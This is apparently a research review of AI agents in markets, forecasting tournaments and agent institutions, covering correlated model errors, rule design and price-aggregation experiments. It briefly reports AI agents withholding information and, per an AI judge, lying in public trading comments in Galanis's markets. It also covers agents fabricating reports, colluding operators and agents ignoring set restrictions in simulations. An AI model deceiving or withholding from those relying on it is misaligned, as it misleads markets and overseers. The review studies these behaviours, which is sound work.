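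Some AI agents apparently find errors in prices. The founder of one AI forecasting company told Alexander that his system had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. He did not expect to repeat this, because the system had already made the easy profits and similar systems were now competing with it. Agents are supposed to improve a market in this way, by trading on mispriced contracts until the prices are corrected and little profit remains.

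Adding more agents does not always help, however. In the spring tournament, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots did better, scoring around −2. Larger teams did worse, and in the summer the combined forecast of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Metaculus weights all team members equally, while a market gives more weight to traders with more money. Bad forecasters in a market should therefore lose influence as they lose money, unless their users keep adding more.

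AI forecasters may not get much better than the best people. Alexander quotes a prediction by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at geopolitical forecasting, because the remaining error comes from chance. Current results fit that prediction, but they would also fit if AI were improving steadily and had only just reached the human level. The argument for wider coverage holds in both cases.

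### Agreement on the right answer

Optimists reply to the charge of monoculture by arguing that a good market should produce agreement. Alexander expects AI forecasters to converge on a shared best method, much as competent accountants should arrive at the same total. On this view, persistent disagreement would be worrying, because it would mean that some forecasters were biased or had missed something.

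The formula for correlated errors partly supports them. In the earlier invented example, the average of a thousand people had a variance of 0.40. If AI judges improved until their individual variance was 0.3, while the correlation between their errors rose to 0.9, a thousand of them would be only slightly more accurate than one. Their average would still have a variance of 0.27, lower than that of the human crowd. Averaging the two groups would lower the variance to 0.17 if their errors were unrelated, so people would still improve the result even if the agents were very accurate. Schoenegger and colleagues also found that averaging human and machine forecasts was more accurate still.

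Agreement alone cannot show that an answer is correct. Chen and colleagues argue that matching reports from copies of one agent should count as a single source. The two AI forecasts about the common cold were close to each other and to the human one, but no one will know until 2040 whether the event forecast as unlikely has happened. People and models can also be wrong in the same direction, as they were when they underestimated AI progress.

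### What could prove the optimists wrong

The optimists don't need every part of their case to hold. Markets could gain from wider coverage even if agents panicked as readily as people. But their case does require that the extra effort agents make easy adds more information than noise. It would be weaker if employers received far more applications and chose worse than before. It also requires agents to represent their users without a consistent bias. Such a bias could show up in purchase records if agents kept favouring particular sellers for reasons their users did not share.

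The argument from temperament would fail if agents abandoned sound private information when they saw others trading the opposite way, or if they all sold as prices fell. Wider coverage is valuable only if agents forecast obscure events well. Researchers could test this on a large random sample of minor questions with no market price to copy. If agents did no better than someone who looked up how often such events happen, a price on every question would be worth little.

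The reply to the monoculture objection holds only if agents are right about as often as their shared confidence implies. If events that nearly all agents rated 90% likely happened only 70% of the time, the agents would be making the same mistake, and their agreement would make it harder to notice.

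## The view that the rules of the institution decide

A third group of researchers thinks that whether AI agents reason well together depends on the rules they act under, which set who may take part, what the institution rewards, what participants can see and how they correct errors. In the earlier product example, people with equally good private signals did far better by voting separately than by choosing in turn.

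Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, ran a similar comparison with language models. Four buyers valued a good at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers had costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. The best possible outcome is three trades with a total gain of 120. Chupilkin kept the values, costs and basic instructions fixed and changed only the trading rules. In a call market, where everyone submits a sealed offer and the highest bids are matched with the lowest asks, the agents achieved 88.6% of the possible gain. When buyers and sellers bargained in random pairs, they achieved 56.4%. Random pairing would have lost about 16% of the gain even if every agent had offered its true value or cost, because it sometimes matches a high-value buyer with a high-cost seller. The rest of the loss came from how the agents bargained.

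Rules that work for people may not work for agents. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated classic experiments with double auctions, in which both buyers and sellers make offers. Markets of language-model agents moved more slowly than human markets towards the price that balances supply and demand, or never reached it, and they allocated goods less efficiently.

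### Rules for reaching reliable conclusions

*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) proposes seven principles based on research into human institutions. Its main example is a scientific journal whose authors and reviewers are AI agents. Four of the principles directly affect what such a group of agents comes to believe.

*Pluralism and independence.* The journal would choose reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families. It would record each review before the reviewers saw one another's. By the formula for correlated errors, five reviewers whose errors correlate at 0.5 are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones. Using different model families would raise that number to 3.6 if it lowered the correlation to 0.1, but only to 1.9 if it lowered the correlation to 0.4.

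Agents can quickly build on a mistaken result, so Törnberg would treat publication as a provisional judgment. The journal would reward replications and well-founded challenges as well as new findings, and link each correction to later papers that relied on the disputed claim. Agents might, however, submit many trivial challenges to collect the rewards.

Journals usually decide both whether a finding is sound and whether it deserves attention, which can distort the scientific record. If 20 teams test a useless drug and each has a 5% chance of a false positive, one team on average will report that it works. A journal that prints only striking results will publish that team's paper and reject the rest. Törnberg suggests separating the two decisions by publishing all sound work and using importance only to rank it.

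Under *contestable authority*, agents would earn editorial power through a record of good decisions, give reasons for each decision and face independent appeals. Promoting agents for past performance can still entrench established reviewers or encourage conformity, and an appeal does little good if the agent hearing it has the same biases as the one that made the decision.

Even the order in which agents check work can matter. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Zhong in which each checker may correct an error or introduce a new one. The checker with the highest ratio of corrections to new errors should go last. Suppose half of all drafts are wrong. One agent corrects 60% of wrong drafts but spoils 10% of correct ones, while another corrects 40% and spoils 2%. If the more careful agent goes last, 16.5% of drafts end up wrong, compared with 19.3% in the opposite order.

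Törnberg's remaining principles are that participants should contribute to shared work, people should set the goals, and institutions should test and revise their rules. His journal would apply the first by requiring operators to earn credits for reviewing before submitting papers.

### Testing rules on matched populations

Törnberg acknowledges that rules derived from human institutions may not work for agents. He proposes comparing populations of agents that have the same models, tasks and resources but different rules. Researchers can't easily do this with human institutions, because two universities with different rules also differ in staff, funding and history.

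For example, two groups of agents could review the same papers, some with planted errors. One group would write reviews independently, and the other would discuss each paper first. If the first group found more errors, the rule about discussion would be the likely reason. Researchers could also vary several rules at once, since a reward that works alone might encourage collusion when combined with another. Törnberg would separately measure what each group can achieve and whether it stays within the goals and limits people have set. A group might make more discoveries under one set of rules but also ignore more of its restrictions.

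Törnberg's working example is MoltJournal, a non-profit journal that he designed and runs. Autonomous research agents use it through a software interface. It puts five of the principles into practice. A lasting operator is accountable for each agent, and the journal records which model produced each contribution. Its rules are in a numbered, machine-readable constitution, and a public log shows activities and decisions. Researchers could use this setup to change a rule and trace what followed, but he has not yet reported such a comparison.

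### Designing all the parts of a market together

Chen and colleagues have gone further and compared different designs in a simulated market. They describe market design as a problem with two levels. A designer chooses rules, and people and agents then adapt to them. The designer should therefore judge the rules by the behaviour they eventually produce:

choose θ to maximise J(θ, π*(θ)), with U_h(θ, π*(θ)) ≥ M_h for every person h

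Here θ stands for the rules, π*(θ) for how participants end up behaving under them, and J for the market's score on the designer's stated objective. U_h is person h's outcome, and M_h is the minimum acceptable outcome, such as what that person gets in the existing market.

Each simulated world has up to 60 prediction-market contracts on whether a dataset will be released by day 12. A sponsor spends a fixed budget on a monitor that gathers evidence, a market maker that is always ready to trade, and a reviewer that decides how contracts pay out. An exchange sets the trading rule. Ten traders have strong agents, ten have weak agents, and ten trade slowly on their own private information. The score J is the reduction in squared error from the starting estimates to the final prices, minus 0.5 for each wrongly settled contract.

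Chen and colleagues wrote down their hypotheses before running the simulation. In one design, they tuned each part of the market for its own goal. For example, they set the monitor to produce as many reports as possible and the exchange to maximise trading. In the joint design, they chose all the settings together to maximise J, provided that slow traders did not lose more than 2 on average. They tuned both designs on ten worlds and tested them on 40 others. The joint design raised J from 2.62 to 4.69 (79%) and did better in 37 of the 40 worlds.

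Nearly all of this gain came from the trading rule. The joint design used batch clearing, which collects orders and executes them together at one price, so fast agents cannot trade ahead of slow people. J was only 2.53 with continuous trading. Batch clearing also turned the slow traders' average loss of 3.4 into a profit of 9.2, but it made no difference when there were no slow traders. The 79% figure therefore depends heavily on the assumption that an exchange pursuing its own interests would choose continuous trading.

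The traders in those tests followed formulas. For six of the test worlds, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku 4.5 read invented news and estimate probabilities, which the simulation used for trading. Batch clearing raised J in all six worlds but slightly reduced slow traders' profits. Claude's estimates were more moderate than the formula-driven agents', so the agents using them no longer traded far ahead of the slow traders.

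Paying the monitor per report raised wrongly settled contracts from 0.80 to 2.22 per world because the reviewer spent effort on repeated reports. Chen and colleagues say that this result follows largely from how they built the simulation. The payment rule also affected who benefited from a better model. Users represented by Sonnet earned 12.5 more than those represented by Haiku when the sponsor paid only for new evidence, but 2.9 more when it paid per report, and the smaller gap could easily be due to chance.

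The gain from planning monitoring and review together fell from 3.0 to −0.3 as evidence became more useful for settling contracts. Chen and colleagues had predicted that the gain would rise, because they expected evidence to replace some of the reviewer's work. A reviewer prepared for the worst case still benefited from evidence when it arrived, even though nobody had coordinated monitoring and review.

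The simulation supports the claim that the value of improving one part of a market depends on the other parts. Making the market maker ideal added 0.37 to J when it was the first improvement and nothing when it was the last. Better information added 0.09 when it came first and 0.33 when it came last. But Chen and colleagues set every parameter themselves, and they have not tested the design with real people or against a simple average of forecasts.

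### Markets that people can steer

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) examines how people could direct a whole economy of agents. It describes agent markets as sandboxes and considers how easily trouble inside one can spread to the human economy. Tomašev and colleagues expect agent markets to develop by accident and be closely connected to everything else unless people design them deliberately. A separate currency for agents, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money, could partly insulate the human economy. But no company or government can arrange this alone, because the degree of separation depends on what everyone else does.

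Tomašev and colleagues base their proposal for fairness on the work of the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Each user's agent would receive the same amount of virtual money to bid for shared resources, such as computing power. Ideally, nobody would then prefer another user's resources and leftover money to their own. Prices would reflect what users want most without giving richer users more influence. But Tomašev and colleagues concede that, with the same budget, a more capable agent may still bid better or do more with what it buys. People without agents would need some other way to have their wishes counted. They also suggest "mission economies", markets designed to direct agents towards a collective goal.

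Hadfield and Koh also regard the future agent economy as a design choice. Besides registration and liability, they discuss how long an institution should keep records of an agent's conduct. Long records discourage cheating but may also lead everyone to rely on a few agents with long, favourable histories. Erasing old records could reduce this herding, though it would also remove useful information.

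### Economy of Minds

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a small economy of this kind that a Harvard-led team built to solve problems. The agents all run on the same model and differ only in their instructions and finances. At each step, agents that consider themselves suited to the task enter an auction. The highest bidder acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. Any reward for solving the problem goes to the agent acting when it is solved.

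Suppose a planner bids 3, a solver bids 5 and a checker bids 8, and the reward for a correct answer is 10. The planner pays 3 to the system and receives 5 from the solver, who receives 8 from the checker. If the answer is correct, the planner gains 2, the solver 3 and the checker 2. If it is wrong, the checker loses 8 while the other two still profit. After enough failures the checker goes bankrupt, and then nobody pays the solver for poor work. Losses can therefore spread backwards through the chain without a manager assigning blame. The system replaces bankrupt agents and creates variations of rich ones.

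On a set of mathematics problems, agents limited to short answers and specialised roles got 15.9% right before training. After training, the best run reached 57.0%, compared with 51.9% for a single agent on the same model without those limits, but the average run reached only 43.9%. On financial research, the economy averaged 52.5%, compared with 45.0% for a single agent. Replacing failed agents apparently mattered more than the auction, since the average fell to 48.0% without the auction but to 26.0% when the economy could not create new agents based on failed ones.

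These results show that rules can improve a group even when all its members share a model. The group may not do as well on questions where nobody can check the answer, because the system needs a reward to learn from. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) reports that the team has tested societies of only 10 to 17 agents and plans to compare them later with single models given equal computing power.

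### When rules fail

If all members of a group believe the same false thing, no way of counting their votes can correct the error. A rule can help only if it brings in information from outside the group's shared belief. Han (2026), in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, tested this by giving agents several reports that repeated one wrong clue. Voting and debate preserved the error. When a rule required each report to match the original record, a small model outperformed, by 68 percentage points, a model almost nine times its size that worked without the rule. But this rule relied on an accurate record, and agents that share a mistaken theory about next year's inflation have nothing comparable to check.

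Participants can also exploit the rules. Törnberg's reviewing credits could encourage superficial reviews, or operators might agree to approve one another's papers. Penalties help only if someone can detect the violation. In a simulation by Han, auditing 10% of reports raised a group's accuracy from 26.5% to 53.5%. When auditors could not recognise a fabricated report, even the heaviest penalty had no effect. Han could not confirm this with real language models because the models reported honestly in all 2,400 decisions.

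Even if nobody games the rules, someone has to choose their objective, and that choice can change which rule looks best. In the simulation by Chen and colleagues, paying for new evidence scored 2.71 and paying per report scored 2.62, after subtracting 0.5 for each wrongly settled contract. With a penalty of 0.25, paying per report would have scored higher, by about 3.18 to 2.91. A trader who loses money to a wrong settlement might want a much larger penalty than a sponsor interested mainly in accurate prices. Törnberg notes that experiments can measure whether agents follow an objective but not whether it is legitimate, and argues that people should choose it and answer to those it affects.

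### What would show that models matter more

The view would be much weaker if changing the model usually altered results more than changing the rules did. The best evidence for that would be an experiment that tried many models under many rules and found that the same models did well under all of them. Fei, Guo and Xiao (2026), in *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow*, ran one of the closest tests to this so far. They organised teams of agents to resemble seven historical governments, including imperial China and Athens, and added a single agent for comparison.

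On simpler office tasks, the best arrangement beat the worst by 57 to 61 percentage points with each of three models, but the best arrangement was different for each model. An arrangement based on Tang dynasty China, in which a reviewer can send plans back, scored 88.2% with MiniMax M2.5 and 27.2% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. With Kimi K2.5, the reviewer sometimes rejected plans 15 times in a row, and most tasks ran out of steps.

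Readers can calculate from the published scores how much of the variation comes from the model, from the rules, and from the particular combination of the two (including chance).

| Experiment | Model | Rules | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chupilkin's markets | 22% | 32% | 46% |
| Fei and colleagues, simpler tasks | 51% | 12% | 37% |
| Fei and colleagues, harder tasks | 94% | 5% | 1% |

Rules mattered more than models in the markets, but models mattered far more on the hardest tasks. The shares depend on which models and rules the researchers chose, and a wider range of rules would probably have increased the middle column. Other experiments found large differences between models. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), the model accounted for 44.8% of the variation in how often agents cooperated. *Where Reliability Lives* (2026) reports that results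 collapsed with weaker models in GovSim, a simulation where agents share a common resource.

Better models may also make some rules unnecessary. Han found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained nothing from rules for keeping information up to date, sending questions to the right expert or filtering reports, apparently because it could do this work itself. But even a capable model can't use evidence it never receives. Han also found that a large model did badly when it was given only some of the clues needed to solve a puzzle, while small models succeeded under a rule that brought the clues together.

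## How far AI agents judge independently of one another

The argument about monoculture depends on the correlation between agents' errors, which the earlier examples assumed. Researchers have measured this correlation on several tasks, and most estimates for different language models fall between about 0.25 and 0.65. At those levels, even a very large population of agents would be worth only one and a half to four independent judges, which favours the pessimists. But the estimates come mainly from exam questions, labelling tasks and simulated trading, and they don't all measure the same thing.

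### Correlated trading decisions

Two traders who both buy an underpriced share may agree simply because they are right. To allow for this, Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, split each trading decision into a part that corrects mispricing and a remainder:

action = λ × (value − price) + remainder

An asset's fundamental value is what it is worth given the income it will pay. Researchers set this value in an experiment, so they know how wrong the price is. λ measures how strongly a model responds to mispricing. Suppose a share worth 120 trades at 100, and a model with a λ of 1.5 orders 36 shares. The corrective part of the order is 1.5 times the gap of 20, or 30 shares. The remaining 6 may be a response to something else, such as a rising price or an analyst's enthusiasm. Across a large population of models, these remainders mostly cancel out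 if they are independent, but push the price in the same direction if they are correlated.

Ross and colleagues gave seven models the same 64 scenarios, which varied the mispricing, recent price movements, volatility and analysts' views. They averaged five answers per model in each scenario, estimated λ for each model and correlated the remainders for all 21 pairs of models. Pairs of more capable models had more similar remainders, whether capability was measured by an exam-style benchmark or by people's ratings of chatbot answers. Sharing a provider made no statistically significant difference to how similar the remainders were.

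The variance of a single model's remainder was 0.021, and averaging over any number of models could not reduce it below 0.010. By the variance formula, that floor equals r times the single-model variance, so r is 0.010/0.021, or about 0.48. The effective number of independent judges therefore cannot exceed 1/0.48, or about two.

The remainder is not always a mistake, since following a price trend or a good analyst can be sensible. Averaging five answers also removes some of each model's random variation, so single orders would probably correlate less. The result about providers is weaker than it sounds because it rests on only three pairs of models that shared a provider. The paper's appendix lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so any panel of seven has three such pairs out of 21.

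A rising correlation is also not enough to support the title's claim about riskier systems. If better models have smaller remainders, the floor could fall even as the correlation rises. The regressions concern only the correlation, so they don't show whether this happens.

Ross and colleagues then simulated 100 rounds of trading in one asset, whose value jumped from 100 to 120 after a third of the rounds and fell to 90 after two thirds. Each market mixed copies of one model with noise traders, who bought and sold at random. As AI traders replaced noise traders, the average distance between price and value shrank steadily. With only AI traders, the distance was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet is the most capable of the three on general benchmarks, but it traded the most cautiously, with a λ of 1.15 against Gemini's 1.51.

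In another experiment, every agent read the same eight comments in each round. When the comments were generic and pointed in different directions, AI traders still kept prices closer to value than noise traders did. When all eight said the displayed value was 25–30% too high, the pricing error grew with the share of AI traders. Markets with only AI traders had five to seven times the error of markets with only noise traders. Every order moved the price towards the true value when the comments were generic, but when they were false, 68% of Gemini's orders did so, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's.

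The false comments also told agents to trade on the lower figure. Models with nothing in common would have mispriced the asset just as badly if they had all followed that instruction, so this result reflects shared information more than shared training. Ross and colleagues make a similar distinction in their appendix, dividing the remainder into a part common to one model family, a part common to everyone in the market and a part specific to each agent. Mixing model families can reduce only the part common to one family.

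Neither market experiment tested a mixture of model families, because each market contained only one. Each condition had five runs in the first experiment and three in the second.

### Correlated errors on other tasks

Larger studies support the finding about capability. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. The rate was 60% across 71 models, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random, and 42% across another 349 models, compared with 13%. People would also agree more often than chance, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues,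 2025) found the same trend across 130 models.

Nobody has established why. Ross and colleagues suggest that capable models learn similar things from overlapping training data, or that developers tune them all towards answers people prefer.

Kim and colleagues did find that models from the same company agreed more on wrong answers, by about seven percentage points in the larger group of models and two in the smaller. An effect of that size would be very hard to detect from three pairs. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions. The models' departures from human ratings correlated at about 0.65, though an unusual human rating would make every model look wrong in the same direction.

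Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent judges a panel of AI models was worth. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine worth 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% expected from nine independent judges of the same quality. Kohli estimated that human panels on the same kinds of task were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, so people's errors are also correlated, but less than the models'.

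Pairwise correlations can understate how often every agent fails at once. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara are each wrong half the time, and Ann's errors are independent of Ben's. The three are never all wrong together if Cara errs only when exactly one of the others does, but they are all wrong a quarter of the time if she errs only when the others are both right or both wrong. Every pair is uncorrelated in both cases. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Josef Chen (2026) found a gap of this kind among 67 models from 21 providers. All of them failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, compared with about 2.3% predicted from their pairwise correlations. Seventeen is a small number, however, and a few errors in the answer key would also make all the models appear to fail together.

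The highest estimate comes from live stock recommendations. *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) recorded daily calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks from February to November 2026. When all three made a call on the same stock, their errors correlated at 0.96, which made them equivalent to 1.03 independent judges. But over 95% of these cases were unanimous Buys, and three advisers who always recommend Buy will be right and wrong together whatever their reasoning. Zhang also did not count Hold as a call, so cases in which one model recommended Sell and another recommended Hold were excluded.

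AI agents' errors are not always highly correlated. In *TriAgent* (2026), a committee of AI agents labelled sentences from financial news as positive, negative or neutral. When at least one of two members mislabelled a sentence, both did so only 13–15% of the time. For two independent judges who each erred a quarter of the time, the figure would be about 14%.

### What unanimity is worth

AI agents may agree because they judge well or because they share a flaw. Counting how many agree does not distinguish between these cases, and a larger count can be more misleading.

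When AI agents share a flaw, their unanimous answers can become less reliable as the group grows. For example, on 95% of a set of yes-or-no questions, each agent might be right 90% of the time, independently of the others. On the other 5%, every agent might give the same wrong answer because of something in their training. Unanimous answers would then be right 93% of the time with three agents, 87% with ten, and only 45% with thirty. As the group grows, it becomes more likely that at least one agent makes an independent mistake and breaks the unanimity. The shared flaw always produces a unanimous answer, so it accounts for a growing share of the unanimous verdicts. Someone who assumed that all thirty agents were independent would be almost certain that their unanimous answer was right.

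Votes alone cannot show whether unanimous answers are correct, because the record of votes would be the same if the opposite answers were correct. Establishing which answers are right, or at least which ones cannot be, requires evidence from outside the votes.

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used contradictions to detect errors that models share. They asked models separately whether sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and whether it is larger. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, and if two models accept both, they share an error. Up to 37% of the claims that two models jointly accepted were false, and this check could establish that at least 11% were false without anyone supplying the answers. It misses the more worrying case in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their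 answers are then consistent.

AI models sometimes agree on wrong answers. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models diagnosed what had gone wrong for students in 100 excerpts from maths tutoring. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with one another but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the human consensus. The humans may have been wrong, but the models' agreement doesn't establish that. Kohli's nine judges were wrong on 9.1% of the items on which they were unanimous, compared with about 0.02% expected if they had judged independently. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) also found that models from different providers made the same confident errors more often than chance would explain.

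### Prompts, private data, memory and mixed providers

Differences in agents' instructions, data and histories could lower the correlation, but the evidence for each is thin.

Rewording the question or making the models' answers more random made almost no difference to Kohli's panel, whose effective number stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the models to reason in writing lowered it to 1.94. These tests show that the correlation does not come from one particular prompt, but every judge received the same new wording, so they don't show what would happen if each judge had its own.

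In *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026) told some agents to preserve capital and others to trade opportunistically, and gave them different starting amounts of cash and shares. When a company announced that it was issuing new shares, markets made up entirely of Mistral agents still placed only buy orders, and all-Qwen markets placed only sell orders. In markets that mixed three model families, all orders were on the same side in only four of 30 cases. The models were small, and mixing them reduced one-sided trading partly because two of the families leaned in opposite directions.

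Giving agents personalities can produce different opinions. In a pilot reported in *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026), personas based on real survey responses raised the diversity of agents' starting views from about 7.5 to 27.7, above the human level of 18.8. The discussions that followed still didn't resemble human ones. Different opinions also don't guarantee independent errors, since a cautious agent and a bold one can misread the same balance sheet in the same way.

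Giving agents private data is more promising in principle, because it gives them different facts instead of different attitudes, but it helps only if they act on that data when others disagree. Li and Bandyopadhyay report that language models did this more than human professionals in the Federal Reserve experiment by Hansen and Lee (2026). But agents that never copy each other can still misinterpret their separate facts in the same way.

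The evidence on whether memory makes copies of a model judge more independently is weaker still. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) let agents write notes to themselves between rounds of a simulated market. Copies of the same model still varied less in their trading strategies than people did. However, the experiment used older models, such as GPT-4o, and had no comparison group without notes. Copies that trade in the same market may also write much the same notes.

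Mixing providers is the remedy researchers have measured most often. The table compares error correlations within and across model families and gives the ceiling each correlation implies.

| Measurement | Same family | Different families | Ceiling on effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Josef Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 | 1.9 rises to 2.2 |
| Josef Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 | 2.5 rises to 2.6 |
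| Kohli, sentence judgments | 0.44 | 0.39 | 2.3 rises to 2.6 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, true or false claims | 0.36 | 0.26 | 2.8 rises to 3.8 |

The last row uses readings of the models' internal activity in place of their written answers. It has the largest drop in correlation, yet the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with a different method of reading the models. This share depends on each model's error rate as well as on the correlation. If two models each accept 20% of false claims, they both accept 9.8% of them at a correlation of 0.36 and 8.2% at 0.26. Halving each model's error rate while leaving the correlation at 0.36 would reduce the share to 4.2%. Replacing an accurate model with a less accurate one to add variety can therefore increase the share of false claims that both models accept.

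However, the table compares different models within a family, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Agents that all run on the same model probably correlate more strongly than these models do, so moving from one model to several may help more than the table suggests.

Even in a market with several model families, one family can also come to place most of the orders when news arrives, because agents choose whether to trade. Li and Bandyopadhyay described the same layoffs in two ways in a market with three model families, where Mistral agents were always a third of the agents. After the factual version, Mistral agents traded at 14.0% of their opportunities and placed 17.5% of all orders. After a version with added explanation, they traded at 74.7% of their opportunities and placed 57.4% of all orders.

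### Evidence from real markets

The best real-world evidence so far concerns people who consult a chatbot. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) compares 21 ChatGPT outages during US trading hours in 2023 and 2024 with the same time of day on the five trading days before each outage. Trading by small investors fell by 5.6% during outages, and indirect measures of disagreement about individual shares rose. Shares also moved together less. The single pattern that best described movements across the market accounted for 11.4% of the variation in returns, down from 17.0%.

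This suggests that a shared model can synchronise thousands of people who never communicate, but it does not show whether they were making the same mistake. He argues that they were, at least when selling, because prices later reversed. Yet *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* also uses ChatGPT outages and reports that prices absorbed information more slowly while the service was down. Shared advice could make investors better informed while making their remaining mistakes more alike.

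He had no access to investors' prompts, ChatGPT's answers or individual accounts. AI agents leave a log of what they read and did, so records of all three would be far more informative for them. Researchers could then compare agents that had the same information but ran on different models with agents that shared a model but had different information and instructions. A stronger test would be for a broker to randomly assign new customers who had no preference to one of several models, so that differences between the groups would come from the models and not from the kinds of people who choose them. A model update would provide another test, since it changes every agent on that model at once but no others.

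Measuring errors also requires a correct answer, which prediction markets and forecasting tournaments eventually supply but share prices rarely do. Researchers would need to weight agents by the money they control and examine turbulent periods separately, because correlations might be higher then. They would also need records from both brokers, who can see the orders, and the companies running the models, which can see the instructions. The same method could cover the wealth-management agents that *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) discusses. If the weighted correlation among agents in ordinary use were 0.05 or less, a large population could be equivalent to 20 or more independent judges, and the monoculture objection would be much weaker. If it stayed near 0.5 despite different users, data and providers, adding agents would do little to improve a market's judgment.

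## Whether AI traders make prices more accurate

Correlated errors limit how much a market gains from extra agents. Agents could still improve prices if they interpret evidence better than the traders they replace, or learn more from other people's trades. Researchers have tested this mainly in laboratory markets. The experiments don't include the forced sales or collusion that can make a pricing error far more damaging.

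### Combining private information

Galanis gave three AI agents separate pieces of information about a company and had them take turns trading a contract that paid £1 if the company's profits passed a target and nothing otherwise. Together, the agents always had enough information to work out whether profits had passed the target, so an ideal market would have ended at a price of £1 or £0.

The agents traded with an automated market maker, a program that accepts any order and uses a formula to set the price. The formula is the logarithmic market scoring rule, which some real prediction markets also use. If the market maker has sold Y Yes shares and N No shares, then

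price of Yes = e^(Y/100) / (e^(Y/100) + e^(N/100))

When Y and N are equal, the price is 0.50. If a trader then buys 50 Yes shares, the price rises to e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + 1) = 1.649/2.649, or about 0.62. Each share costs slightly more than the one before, so she pays £28.09 in all, or about 56p a share. She gains £21.91 if the answer is Yes and loses the £28.09 if it is No. The number 100 in the formula is the liquidity parameter. If it were 1,000, the same order would move the price only to 0.51.

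A trader who thinks Yes has a 62% chance should stop buying when the price reaches 62%, because the next share would cost more than she expects it to pay. The price after each trade therefore matches the trader's estimate, provided she wants the highest average profit on that trade alone.

Galanis set four puzzles. In the easiest, each agent knew whether sales in one of three countries had passed a target, and the contract paid if sales in at least two had. If the first agent knows that its country passed the target, the chance of a payout is 75%, so it should move the price to 0.75. The second agent can infer this result from the price, which would otherwise have been 0.25. If its own country also passed the target, it should move the price to 1.

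In the medium and hard puzzles, the contract paid only if all three countries had succeeded. In the medium puzzle, the last agent to trade knew that its country had failed, so it could price the contract correctly without knowing the other two results. In the hard puzzle, all three countries had succeeded, and the last agent had to infer the other two results from earlier prices.

In the hardest puzzle, each agent knew the results for every country except its own, and the contract paid only if exactly two of the three countries had succeeded. All three had, so the correct price was 0. Agent A saw that countries B and C had succeeded. The contract would therefore pay only if country A had failed, so agent A should set the price at 0.50. Agent B also saw two successes and should leave the price there.

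Agent C can now work out whether country C succeeded, because agent B left the price alone. Agent A's price shows that countries B and C did not both fail. If they had, agent A would have known that the contract could not pay. So if country C had failed, agent B would have concluded that country B had succeeded, counted exactly two successes and raised the price to 1. Agent B did not, so country C must have succeeded. That makes three successes, and agent C should push the price down to 0.

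This is a version of a well-known logic puzzle about dirty faces, in which each child can see every face but their own. The models described the puzzle fairly accurately when Galanis asked about it separately, but he found no sign that the agents recognised it while trading. In theory, fully rational traders would reach the right price in all four puzzles.

Galanis ran 1,772 markets in January 2026 with eight models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. In April he ran another 576 with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

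| Puzzle | Median price of the true outcome, January | Markets ending within 0.10 of the truth: four strongest January teams | Same measure: April teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Near 1 | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | Near 1 | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | 0.73 | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Hardest | 0.50 | 22.2% | 16.7% |

The April models did better on every puzzle except the hardest, where the stronger models mainly helped by making fewer confident mistakes. In that puzzle, 30.3% of markets across all the January teams ended within 0.10 of the wrong answer, compared with 10.4% of the April markets. Two thirds of the April markets finished near 0.50. A price near 0.50 does less damage than a confident error, but it gives people no information about the answer.

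Letting agents post public comments made no detectable difference to accuracy. One honest comment from agent A, telling agent B that country B had succeeded, could have solved the hardest puzzle, but the agents often withheld what they knew. Their public comments averaged 40 words, compared with 84 for their private notes, and an AI judge found more withholding and lying in the three harder puzzles than in the easiest.

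Feedback didn't help either. Galanis ran another 1,728 markets in which agents first read a summary of the earlier results. The summary explained which conditions had affected accuracy and profits, but not how to draw conclusions from a price, so this was a weak test of whether agents can learn to trade better.

Galanis compares the agents' limit with experiments in which most people manage at most two steps of reasoning about what others are thinking. His results show that AI agents can combine scattered facts when the reasoning is short. But no people traded in his markets, so the results don't show whether the agents do this better than human traders.

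### Following other traders

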